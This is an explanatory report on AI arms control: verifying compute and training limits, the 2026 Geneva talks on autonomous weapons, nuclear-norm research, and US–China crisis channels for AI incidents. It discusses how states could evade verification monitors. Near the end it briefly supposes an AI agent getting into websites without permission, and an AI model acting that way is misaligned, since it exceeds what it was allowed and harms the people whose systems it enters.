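An inspector could compare the serial numbers of AI chips in a data centre with the manufacturers' sales records. This needs no new technology, although no arms control treaty has used it for AI chips. It would miss smuggled chips and those made in a secret factory.

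A chip could also count its own operations, so that an inspector could see how much work it had done. Ansari describes a proposal to spread 10,000 small security circuits across a chip, which would take up less than 1% of an H100. Nobody had built a working version, and one estimate is that development would take 18 months to four years, with another four years before enough chips had the circuits. If work began in 2026, that point would come in about 2031 to 2034. By then more countries may make advanced chips, and some might leave the circuits out. The H100 already has counters that record its activity, but its makers meant them for finding faults, and software can interfere with them.

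#### Data centres

Large data centres are hard to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for undeclared ones with satellite and infrared images, suppliers' records and inspections of suspicious sites. At a declared site, both sides could watch the entrances so that nobody moves chips in or out unnoticed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this as highly feasible in under two years, because data centres already have fences and cameras, and the superpowers watched each other's missile plants in a similar way.

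*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes protecting trade secrets by inspecting only the largest sites and checking randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering. These inspections would not show what the chips are computing. A state could also avoid inspection by spreading its training over many small sites, and methods for doing so are improving.

#### Power use

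An electricity meter or an infrared camera shows that a building is using a lot of power. Ansari rates this method as ready to use as a rough check. But a steady load could come from weather forecasting or drug research as easily as from AI. The number of chips is also hard to estimate from power use if a site mixes old chips with newer, more efficient ones. Ansari found no published estimate of how often the method would misclassify other work as AI training.

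#### Training runs

To enforce a limit on training, inspectors have to distinguish training from inference, which means running a finished model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would slow the connections between chips. Chips training a large model together have to exchange data constantly, so slow connections would hinder training but still allow chatbots to run.

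Another method is to measure the current that flows into a chip. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a clamp-on probe to record the current supplied to one Nvidia H200 for 23.4 hours. He taught a program to recognise idling and inference and to flag anything else. It detected all 188 episodes of training that he had hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The probe needs no access to the model or its data, so it may reveal fewer secrets than a software inspection.

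This is a good result, but Kimpson used only one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. He also found that if the operator corrupts the recordings of permitted work, the monitor can miss training without any sign of failure. False alarms would also be a problem. At a rate of one per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour, so inspectors would have to combine the signals from many chips before investigating.

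Two other studies from 2026, which Kimpson summarises, identified training correctly 97% and 98% of the time. In both, detection fell sharply against some disguises that the software had not been trained on. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that both sides could trust to record a data centre's network traffic, but the device is still only a design.

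A larger problem is that using AI to choose targets is inference, which these methods would count as permitted work. They could verify a limit on building powerful new models, but not a limit on how an army uses the models it already has.

#### Records of human authorisation

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, 2013) proposes a way to verify limits on use. A state would record who approved each attack and what that person saw. It would keep the records secret but give an international body a hash of each one, a short code calculated from the whole record that would change if even one word were altered. If another state later complained about an attack, the state that carried it out would have to produce a record that matched the code.

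Hashing the records of officers' approvals would make it hard to invent an approval after a complaint. It wouldn't prove that an officer had thought about the decision, because the record of a careful approval could look much like one made by someone who pressed "approve" 50 times in a minute. A state could also fake the approval during the attack, or leave an attack out of the records and deny responsibility. Banks and software companies use hashing every day, but no arms control treaty requires such records. They would be of little use for nuclear launch, since their first real test would come after a nuclear attack.

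### Software inside a weapon

Inspectors have sometimes told apart weapons that look the same. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked alike from outside, only one of which a 1987 treaty banned. Inspectors distinguished them by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Both sides could trust the measurement because it depended on physics, and the Soviet Union couldn't change the result without changing the warheads.

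An inspection cannot show that an autonomous drone will stay within agreed limits, because its software can be changed afterwards. Suppose an inspector confirms on Monday that a drone fires only after a human approves the target. On Tuesday, its owner sends the whole fleet an update that removes this step. The drones look the same, and the state has rearmed in less time than it would need to build one missile. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that can cheat this quickly must be monitored much more closely, and such close monitoring is the most likely to expose its secrets.

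Lamberth and Scharre consider two technical answers. A device on each weapon could report every change to its software. But armies also update software for innocent reasons, and a burst of updates just before a war might look like cheating and make the crisis worse. Alternatively, the manufacturer could build the restriction into a chip that nobody can reprogram. An inspector would then have to check that the weapon contained this chip, and that its owner hadn't replaced it or added a second one.

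States could instead agree on rules for weapons' observable behaviour. Two navies might agree that their uncrewed ships will keep a certain distance from crewed ones and give a recognisable warning before they fire. It wouldn't matter how each navy programmed its ships. An update could still change the behaviour overnight, but the other navy would notice the first time a ship broke the rule.

### How far the pessimists are right

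Dasdan thinks AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons in almost every respect. He argues that its civilian and military uses are inseparable, the field is cheap to enter, nothing else can replace the technology, and verification is impossible. The same technology brings both wealth and military power, so a state that holds back gives up both. His paper is preliminary, and the comparison rests on his own judgements about each factor. "Impossible" is too strong for verifying large training runs, but fair for most software inside weapons.

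Matthijs Maas was more hopeful in *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), where he drew three lessons from nuclear weapons. The first is that norms and institutions can slow the spread of a weapon even when many states could build it. The second is that a small community of experts can prepare the way for an agreement, as scientists and strategists did before the superpowers limited missile defences. The third is a warning that complex systems whose parts quickly affect one another will sometimes fail in ways nobody foresaw, so a human who is formally in control may be unable to prevent an accident. If Maas is right, even a perfectly verified rule about human control would not remove all of the danger.

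Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American government laboratory, make a point similar to his second lesson when they call on AI researchers to help invent the equivalent of the neutron detector. Researchers can't yet examine a model's inner workings and show, in a way that satisfies experts on both sides, that it won't do something dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz concede that governments may not be ready for AI arms control and that confidence-building measures may have to come first. They want research to start before a treaty is in prospect, which makes sense if the tools take years to develop.

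Politics may also change faster than the technology. New leaders or unrest at home can create the uncertainty that makes rivals willing to agree, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, a summary of Vaynman's 2026 book. Governments that already had tested verification methods could take advantage of such a moment.

The case for narrow limits is stronger than the case against them, but the limits that are easiest to check would not do the most to restrain the use of AI in war. Inspectors could probably detect a huge training run, but armies can fight with smaller models or with ones they already have. Nuclear powers can easily promise that humans will control launches, but nobody can check the promise. Limits on autonomous weapons that target people are hard to agree on because armies value these weapons, and hard to verify because software decides whom they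 attack.

### Which checks would catch an individual

Most of these checks are designed to detect things that only a state or a large company has. Someone with eight H100 chips would need about 100 years to complete a training run that 10,000 of them could finish in a month. The eight chips would use about as much power as a few electric ovens, which is too little to detect by satellite. An individual also has little reason to train a large model when they can download one.

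Records from cloud companies are more useful because they show who rented which chips and for how long. Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as ready for use. Together with identity checks, it could expose a criminal group that rented thousands of chips. A group that split its orders among several companies would be harder to spot, and the records wouldn't distinguish a hacker running an open-weight model on one rented chip from any other small customer.

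Cameras and guards at a data centre could catch an employee stealing chips, whether he worked for a gang or a foreign government. Records of authorisation could expose an officer who attacked without permission, but there would be no such records for a terrorist with a home-made armed drone. A ban on small armed drones could give police a reason to arrest the terrorist before he used it, if they knew about him.

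Ansari recommends devices that reveal tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, instead of trying to make tampering impossible. Rival states know whom to question when a seal in a government's data centre is broken, and they can suspend the agreement. A broken seal on a stolen chip is evidence of a crime, but the police still have to find the thief.

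## The negotiations on autonomous weapons

Governments have been discussing limits on autonomous weapons since 2013, but nobody has found a reliable way to verify such limits. Most of the talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons likely to cause needless suffering or to kill civilians indiscriminately.

### How the convention works

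The convention contains only general rules. Its bans are in separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and incendiary bombs. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols and can reject the others, so governments can add a rule about a new weapon without reopening the old rules. They last added a protocol in 2003, on unexploded munitions.

The 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Ukraine. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Major military powers might not take part otherwise, since smaller countries could outvote them. But the rule tends to produce weak agreements, limited to what every party will accept, according to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times, 2026).

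Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons often cite the convention's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. It prohibits using lasers designed to blind people permanently, or transferring them to any state or non-state entity. At the time, the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser, and a Chinese company was offering a portable one for sale. Governments agreed on the ban before any army had used such weapons widely, and the weapons have hardly appeared in war since.

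However, armies gave up little by accepting the protocol. They can still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, even if these sometimes damage someone's eyes, and they have many other ways to disable a soldier. Autonomy is harder to give up, because a drone that chooses its own targets can keep fighting when the enemy jams its radio. The protocol is good evidence that states can ban a weapon before it spreads, but weaker evidence that they will ban one they expect to need.

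It may also be too late to ban autonomous weapons before anyone uses them. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently had already appeared in some conflicts. But International Business Times UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* cites experts who had seen no evidence of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use.

### The expert group's report

The talks began with informal meetings. In 2016 the parties set up the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), and in 2023 they gave it the more definite task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). An instrument can be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, so governments that disagreed about a treaty could still work on the same text.

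The group met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch. According to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026), he explained on September 3, 2026, with a day and a half left, that he had deleted a paragraph from the draft because some delegations wouldn't accept the word "shall", which sounded like a treaty. Changing it to "should" could have weakened duties that states already have.

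The group adopted its report by consensus on September 4. The following week, In den Bosch summarised it at a preparatory meeting, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report describes what a lethal autonomous weapon system is and affirms that international humanitarian law applies to it. It calls for "control and human judgment" in using these weapons, and for measures to reduce risks at each stage from design to use. Under the report, people must be able to understand a weapon's likely effects, and they remain responsible for what it does.

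Much of the argument was about the human role. In March the American delegation reportedly objected to the phrase "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgment and care" instead. The phrase "control and human judgment" is close enough to both wordings for everyone to accept, but it leaves open how much an officer has to know or do before a weapon fires.

The description of the weapons also matters because it determines which ones any later rules would cover. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the previous December, refers to weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Under this wording, a drone that searches a field and picks a tank by itself is an autonomous weapon. A drone probably isn't one if a pilot picks the tank and software steers for the last few seconds because the enemy is jamming the radio, since a person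 selected the target.

Several delegations regretted what the report left out. Brazil said earlier drafts had called for weapons to be reliable and predictable, and for their use to be traceable so that investigators could establish what had happened. Norway wished the report had included a requirement that a human approve any major change to a weapon's mission or targets, and Ireland wished it had included a legal review after modifications. These gaps are serious because an army can easily change a weapon's software. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded basic changes at the last minute.

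### Prohibiting some weapons and regulating the rest

Many governments that want a treaty favour two tiers of rules. The first would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unacceptable in any circumstances. The second would allow the others under certain conditions.

In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which promotes respect for the laws of war, proposed banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. The proposal would let states use other autonomous weapons only against "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and radar stations. The ICRC also wants to ban weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict, and has long recommended limits on the time and area in which an autonomous weapon may operate.

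A tank is a military target wherever it is, and software can often recognise one. A school becomes a military target only if an army uses it, for example as a barracks, and a drone cannot easily detect whether the soldiers have left. People are even harder to classify, because a soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight is no longer a lawful target, and a man with a rifle may be a hunter. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told the American broadcaster NPR that the risk of misidentifying a target was very high.

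A person who launches an autonomous drone may not know whom it will attack, whereas an artillery crew chooses where and when its shell lands. This difference weakens the objection that a shell can't recognise a surrender either. A stronger, practical objection is that a ban on targeting people would remove one of the uses armies want most, because they spend much of their effort fighting soldiers.

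### What governments want and why

Supporters of a treaty think the existing law is too general. Austria warned in September that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other campaign groups fear that nobody will be held responsible for unlawful killings by machines. They want rules before armies depend on the weapons, because a ban would be much harder to get afterwards.

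According to International Business Times UK, the United States says that existing law applies, and it prefers non-binding guidelines, which it proposed to draft over five years. Its delegate said in September that the experts needed more time to work out how the law applies to autonomous weapons and when states should review modified ones. That partly supports the other side, since a law can hardly be clear enough if governments are still working out what it requires. Guidelines could make the law clearer and would be easier to revise as the technology changes, but a government could ignore them once they became inconvenient.

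Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing reason for new prohibitions. It argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians, and that each state should decide what form human control takes. The first claim may be true of some weapons, such as one that hits a tank more accurately than a shell would. But if each state can define human control for itself, a rule requiring it would not restrict what any state does.

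China supports new rules if everyone agrees to them. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report, lists it among the countries that backed a protocol in November or were open to one. But in a 2022 paper, China defined unacceptable weapons very narrowly. Among other things, they would have to be impossible to switch off once launched. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China may be conceding little by supporting new rules.

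India voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. It now accepts the experts' report but wants to continue discussions rather than start negotiating. It worries that a stigma on the technology would hold back civilian research, and it has pointed out that states face different threats. Two of its neighbours, China and Pakistan, have nuclear weapons and have fought wars with it.

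More surprisingly, the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua lists Ukraine among the countries that supported a protocol or would accept one, even though Ukraine relies heavily on drones and its engineers are adding autonomy to get around Russian jamming. This position may carry little risk for Ukraine, because many of its drones still attack targets that a pilot has chosen, and Russia can veto any protocol that would in practice bind only Ukraine.

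### The autumn of 2026

On October 29 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, called on the convention's members to begin negotiating an instrument. The vote was 163 to five, with nine abstentions, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, published by an advocacy group. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The first resolution passed in 2023 by 152 votes to four, and the United States did not vote against it.

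The vote overstates support for a treaty, because an "instrument" could still be a set of guidelines. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of binding rules. The resolution doesn't bind the convention's members.

The states met in Geneva on November 16 for a Review Conference, which they hold about every five years. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, had proposed that they negotiate a draft protocol by 2028, and seven other countries wanted one in 2027. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session. No other state supported the demand. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia was deliberately obstructing the talks, while the Americans, who also opposed a binding treaty, were looking for a compromise.

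The conference ended early on Saturday, November 21. The members gave the expert group two more years to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. The instrument will cover how international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it, alongside other possible measures. The members have not decided whether it will be binding. In 2028 the group is to recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

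Some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The verb may matter less than it seems, since the General Assembly set up a committee in 2019 to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime and adopted one five years later. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a treaty, while the experts in Geneva don't know whether they are. One government can also block a treaty in 2028 as easily as it could in 2026.

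Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the new mandate a significant achievement and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. In September, the ICRC's delegate had told the preparatory meeting that the group's old mandate was finished. The new mandate goes further because it requires the group to write an instrument rather than list what one might contain. But the governments that oppose binding rules kept their veto and gave no sign of changing their minds.

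### A treaty without the major powers

Governments that want a ban could write a treaty outside the convention. In 1996 the convention's members tightened their rules on landmines but didn't ban mines that go off when a person steps on them. Canada then invited willing governments to write a separate treaty banning them, and 122 countries signed it in December 1997. Norway led a similar effort that produced a treaty in 2008 against cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Stop Killer Robots has suggested using the UN General Assembly this time, according to Anews, because no single country has a veto there.

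The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions achieved a lot without the United States, Russia or China. Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines, and the legal trade in them has almost stopped. The United States never joined, yet it hardly used such mines after the Gulf War of 1991. By the end of 2023, members of the cluster munition treaty had destroyed all their declared stocks.

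The war in Ukraine has put both treaties under strain. Russia, which belongs to neither, has used both kinds of weapon on a large scale. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and agreed in 2024 to send it anti-personnel mines, even though Ukraine was a member of the landmine treaty. In 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations under that treaty, which doesn't let a country's withdrawal take effect while that country is at war.

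Lithuania left the cluster munition treaty in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, and they had joined when an invasion seemed much less likely. They decided that it had become too dangerous to give up a weapon their likely enemy was using.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably face this problem sooner, because armies expect more from autonomy than they did from mines. Shaming governments that did not join would also be harder, because it is harder to prove that an attack was autonomous than to prove that a field was mined.

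Singapore argued in September that a treaty on autonomous weapons would hardly be effective without the states leading their development. Even some arms-producing states in Europe might not join. NPR listed France and Germany among the countries calling for a timetable to negotiate binding rules, but The Guardian reported that they opposed a binding law.

A treaty negotiated outside the Geneva talks could still be useful, because it would settle definitions and stop companies in member countries from making or exporting the banned weapons. The prospect of one might also make the Geneva talks more productive, since the United States and Russia could influence a text written there but not one written without them. Such a treaty would do little to restrain two armies already fighting each other with drones, unless both governments had joined and trusted each other to comply.

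### Would a ban stop armed groups and criminals?

The UN human rights office has warned that autonomous weapons that target people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals unless states ban them. A ban could limit this access because armed groups get many of their weapons from states, through theft, capture, purchase or gifts from friendly governments. They could not get autonomous weapons this way if no factory made them. A treaty could also require its members to criminalize building such weapons, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for chemical weapons.

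The Geneva text is weak on this point so far. The laser protocol forbids transfers to non-state entities, but Armenia complained that the experts' draft of September 3 did not address transfers of autonomous weapons or the risk of their ending up in the wrong hands.

Cheap commercial drones are the main difficulty for a treaty. In 2016 and 2017 Islamic State dropped grenades on Iraqi soldiers in Mosul from drones of the kind that photographers buy. Small computers and software that recognises people in a video are also ordinary products, and a treaty wouldn't take them off the market. A home-made autonomous weapon would be crude, but that matters less to a terrorist than to an army. A terrorist who wants to kill anyone in a crowd doesn't need a weapon that can tell combatants from civilians, as soldiers do, and that ability is the hardest part to build.

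A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would probably keep the advanced ones, such as swarms that cooperate and resist jamming, away from most armed groups for some years. It would do much less to keep simple ones from them, judging by what happened with landmines. As factory-made mines became harder to get, many armed groups made their own, and improvised mines now cause a large share of recorded mine casualties.

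Autonomy also makes a criminal's drone harder to stop and the criminal harder to catch. Police can sometimes jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, or trace the link to find the pilot. A drone that needs no pilot has no such link, so police would have to stop it with nets, guns or other drones, and look for whoever bought the parts.

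## Norms and crisis communication between governments

Governments that can't agree on a treaty about autonomous weapons may still share norms about what is unacceptable and agree to talk when something goes wrong. Norms and hotlines have no inspectors or penalties, but some have lasted for decades between governments that distrusted each other.

### Why a state might keep a rule that nobody enforces

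Suppose an air force could gain an advantage by bombing a hospital that treats enemy officers. A norm forbids the attack, but no police will arrest the government that orders it. The government might hold back anyway to protect its reputation, because allies may stop selling it weapons. It may also fear reciprocity, meaning that the enemy will bomb its hospitals in return.

Reciprocity deters a government from attacking only if the government cares enough about the future. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack is worth 30 to it and that retaliation would cause losses of 5 in every later year. If the government values each year 90% as much as the one before, the future losses add up to 5 × 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45, and it does not attack. If it values each year only half as much as the one before, perhaps because its rulers expect to lose power soon, the losses add up to 5 and it attacks.

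A norm can also become part of how a state works. Parliament makes it a crime to attack hospitals, officers learn this in training, and military lawyers take hospitals off target lists. A leader who wants to bomb a hospital then has to overrule many people. Some will refuse because they believe it is wrong, and a leader who shares that belief may never consider it.

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes how norms spread. Campaigners first persuade a few governments. After a tipping point, which rarely comes before about a third of states have adopted the norm, others follow because they don't want to look bad. Eventually people take the norm for granted. Finnemore and Sikkink add that some states matter more than others. A norm on military AI would achieve little without the countries that have the most military AI.

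Reputation and reciprocity work only when other states can see a violation, so they do little to enforce a norm about the software inside a weapon. Law, training and belief can restrain people even when other states cannot see what they do, but this restraint weakens as armies hand decisions to software, which follows a rule only if someone has programmed it in.

### The nuclear taboo

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Fear of retaliation explains much of the restraint between the superpowers, but the United States also refrained while it had the only nuclear weapons, until 1949, and in its later wars against North Vietnam and Iraq, which had none. Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that American leaders held back partly because they came to see these weapons as unacceptable.

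Her best evidence comes from records of what officials said in private. According to the minutes of a National Security Council meeting in March 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state agreed that the taboo on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed, which suggests that it was constraining them. In 1968 General William Westmoreland had a small group study whether nuclear weapons could help defend the American base at Khe Sanh in Vietnam. Washington told him to stop, for fear that the press would find out.

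These cases have other explanations. Scientists advising the Pentagon concluded in 1967 that nuclear weapons would give no decisive advantage in Vietnam, which had few good targets, and might lead the Soviet Union to supply some to the other side. T.V. Paul, in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), puts more weight on reputation and the fear of setting a precedent. He calls the restraint a tradition rather than a taboo. The difference matters in a desperate war, because a leader who worries only about his reputation may decide that winning is worth the damage to it.

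### What Americans say they would support

Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested the nuclear taboo on the American public in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). Participants read an invented news report about an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was working on a nuclear bomb, then chose whether to destroy it with conventional or nuclear weapons. Either attack would kill about 1,000 Syrian civilians. The nuclear attack always had a 90% chance of success, while the researchers randomly varied the conventional attack's chance.

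When both attacks had a 90% chance of success, about 19% of people preferred the nuclear one. That share rose to about 39% when the conventional attack's chance was 70%, and to just over half when it was 45%. People who thought nuclear weapons were simply forbidden would not have changed their minds so easily.

Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) recreated the choice that President Harry Truman faced in 1945. In their story, Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier and kills 2,403 people, the death toll at Pearl Harbor. The United States invades, and the invasion stalls. The president can either order a march on Tehran, in which about 20,000 American soldiers would die, or drop a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender.

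| The alternative to the invasion | Share who preferred it |
|---|---|
| Nuclear attack that kills 100,000 civilians | 56% |
| Nuclear attack that kills 2 million civilians | 48% |
| Conventional bombing that kills 100,000 civilians | 67% |

Respondents were 11 percentage points less willing to kill 100,000 civilians with a nuclear bomb than with conventional bombs, so the aversion to nuclear weapons was modest. The norm against killing civilians was not much stronger. In another version of the scenario, the United States could end the war by letting Iran's supreme leader stay on as a spiritual figurehead, but about 40% still preferred the nuclear attack.

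These studies show that public opinion would not reliably stop a president from using nuclear weapons. They are weaker evidence of what a president would do, since respondents had only a few minutes and no allies or generals to argue with. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly studied records of American war games from the Cold War and found that the officials and strategists who played them were much more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than the survey respondents. The taboo may therefore be stronger among those who make the decision. It would be unwise to expect the public to uphold a norm about AI, which is much newer and has no event like Hiroshima to reinforce it.

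### Declarations on military AI

Since 2023 governments have produced several texts that might grow into such a norm. None is legally binding.

| Text | Who joined | Who stayed out | What it asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Call to action, The Hague, February 2023** | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Israel attended but did not sign; the hosts did not invite Russia | Responsible use, in line with international law |
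| **Political Declaration, November 2023** | 58 states by late 2024, including the United States, Britain and France | China, Russia and India | Legal reviews, testing, training and a way to switch systems off |
| **Blueprint for action, Seoul, September 2024** | 61 states, including the United States | China attended but did not endorse it | Human control over nuclear decisions, and safeguards against helping anyone spread weapons of mass destruction |
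| **US–China statement, November 2024** | The United States and China | The other seven nuclear powers were not party to it | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| **Declaration, A Coruña, February 2026** | 35 of the 85 states attending, including Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine | The United States and China | Human responsibility, clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing |

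The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States drafted, is the most practical of these texts. It calls for senior officials to oversee the most consequential uses, such as weapons, and for armies to train the people who use AI not to trust it too much. Armies can write these steps into their own regulations, so officers may follow them without knowing that the declaration exists. But the declaration does not ban any weapon, and the states that endorsed it are mostly American allies and partners. The final version also left out an early draft's call for human control of nuclear decisions.

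Support for a norm did not grow over the three summits at The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña. The number of signatories fell, partly because the later texts were more specific and so harder to agree to. Still, the United States and China, the two leading military AI powers, both signed in 2023, and neither did in 2026. The Dutch defence minister said in A Coruña that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to fall behind Russia and China.

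Both governments' accounts of the meeting between Biden and Xi in Lima in November 2024 include a single sentence on nuclear control. It covers "the decision to use" nuclear weapons, but not the warnings on which a president might base that decision.

Trump and Xi may have extended the idea to conventional war when they met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI.) Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, quoted Xi only as saying that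 the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

The meaning of human involvement is also unclear. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. If approving the whole operation were enough, a president who ordered the campaign in the war with Iran would meet the requirement even if software had chosen all 13,000 targets. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. A norm can start this way, but an army can't train its officers to follow an unwritten rule.

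### Hotlines and rules at sea

Confidence-building measures require less of a government than most norms do, because it has to explain itself but doesn't have to give up a weapon or a way of fighting.

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, a message between Washington and Moscow could take half a day to arrive and be ready to read. The two governments set up a direct line the following year. It used teleprinters rather than telephones, which gave translators time to work and made it harder for a leader to say something rash.

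The hotline proved useful during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, the United States sent aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier why, so that Moscow would not think the United States was joining the war. The message was believable partly because Soviet forces in the area could watch what the aircraft did next.

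Later governments extended the system. War on the Rocks (2026), an online defence magazine, reports that the superpowers agreed in 1987 to set up centres for reducing nuclear risks, and that the centres' role grew in 2013 to include cyber crises. President Barack Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election. Because that warning was a threat, it shows that the channel can be used to deter as well as to calm a crisis.

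The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships had been following each other so closely that they sometimes collided. The two navies agreed to keep clear of each other's formations, to signal their manoeuvres, and not to practise attacks by aiming their guns at each other's ships. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints. Serious incidents became rarer, but in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea.

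The agreement worked partly because both navies wanted to avoid accidents and neither had to give up a ship. A captain who saw a dangerous manoeuvre could also radio the other captain and ask what he was doing.

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Horowitz and Scharre proposed an international agreement on autonomous incidents, because an uncrewed ship has no captain to radio. The agreement would set out how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near other countries' forces, and how governments should share information after something goes wrong. For example, if an uncrewed ship rammed a patrol boat, its owner might have to say within hours whether anyone had ordered the collision, and keep similar ships in port until engineers found the fault.

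Such an agreement could let governments excuse deliberate attacks as software faults. To reduce the temptation, the software's owner should have to pay for the damage whether or not it meant to cause it. The owner would then have a reason to fix its software, and a government that ordered an attack would gain less by calling it an accident.

The United States and China already have military communication channels, but these have tended to fail when the two governments most needed them. China suspended contacts in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that the two governments agreed in November 2023 to restore the suspended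 contacts but made limited use of them afterwards.

Military contacts between the United States and China increased in the autumn of 2026. Defence officials discussed crisis communication in Washington on November 2 and 3, and another group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. The two militaries are also working on a memorandum about preventing accidents. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) attributes the memorandum's slow progress to differing views within the American administration.

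### The channel for AI incidents

After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, their governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a separate channel for AI incidents. They also promised to speed up work on military crisis communication, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) notes that the White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", although the Chinese account still called it AI.

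American and Chinese officials had met about AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that this time the dialogue is part of the trade negotiations. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the September round. They have easy access to their presidents, but neither runs an army or a cyber agency. If an AI system broke into a military network, officials might first have to decide whether to use the AI channel or the military one.

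In November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The summit in Shenzhen brought a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next round of the dialogue would be on November 27. Neither government appears to have announced a result since.

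Basic questions about the channel are still open, including which incidents it should cover. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asks whether an "incident" means a stolen model, a break-in that uses AI or a market crash. Kyle Chan expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests a much lower threshold, with one government notifying the other whenever an AI agent gets into websites in the other's country without permission.

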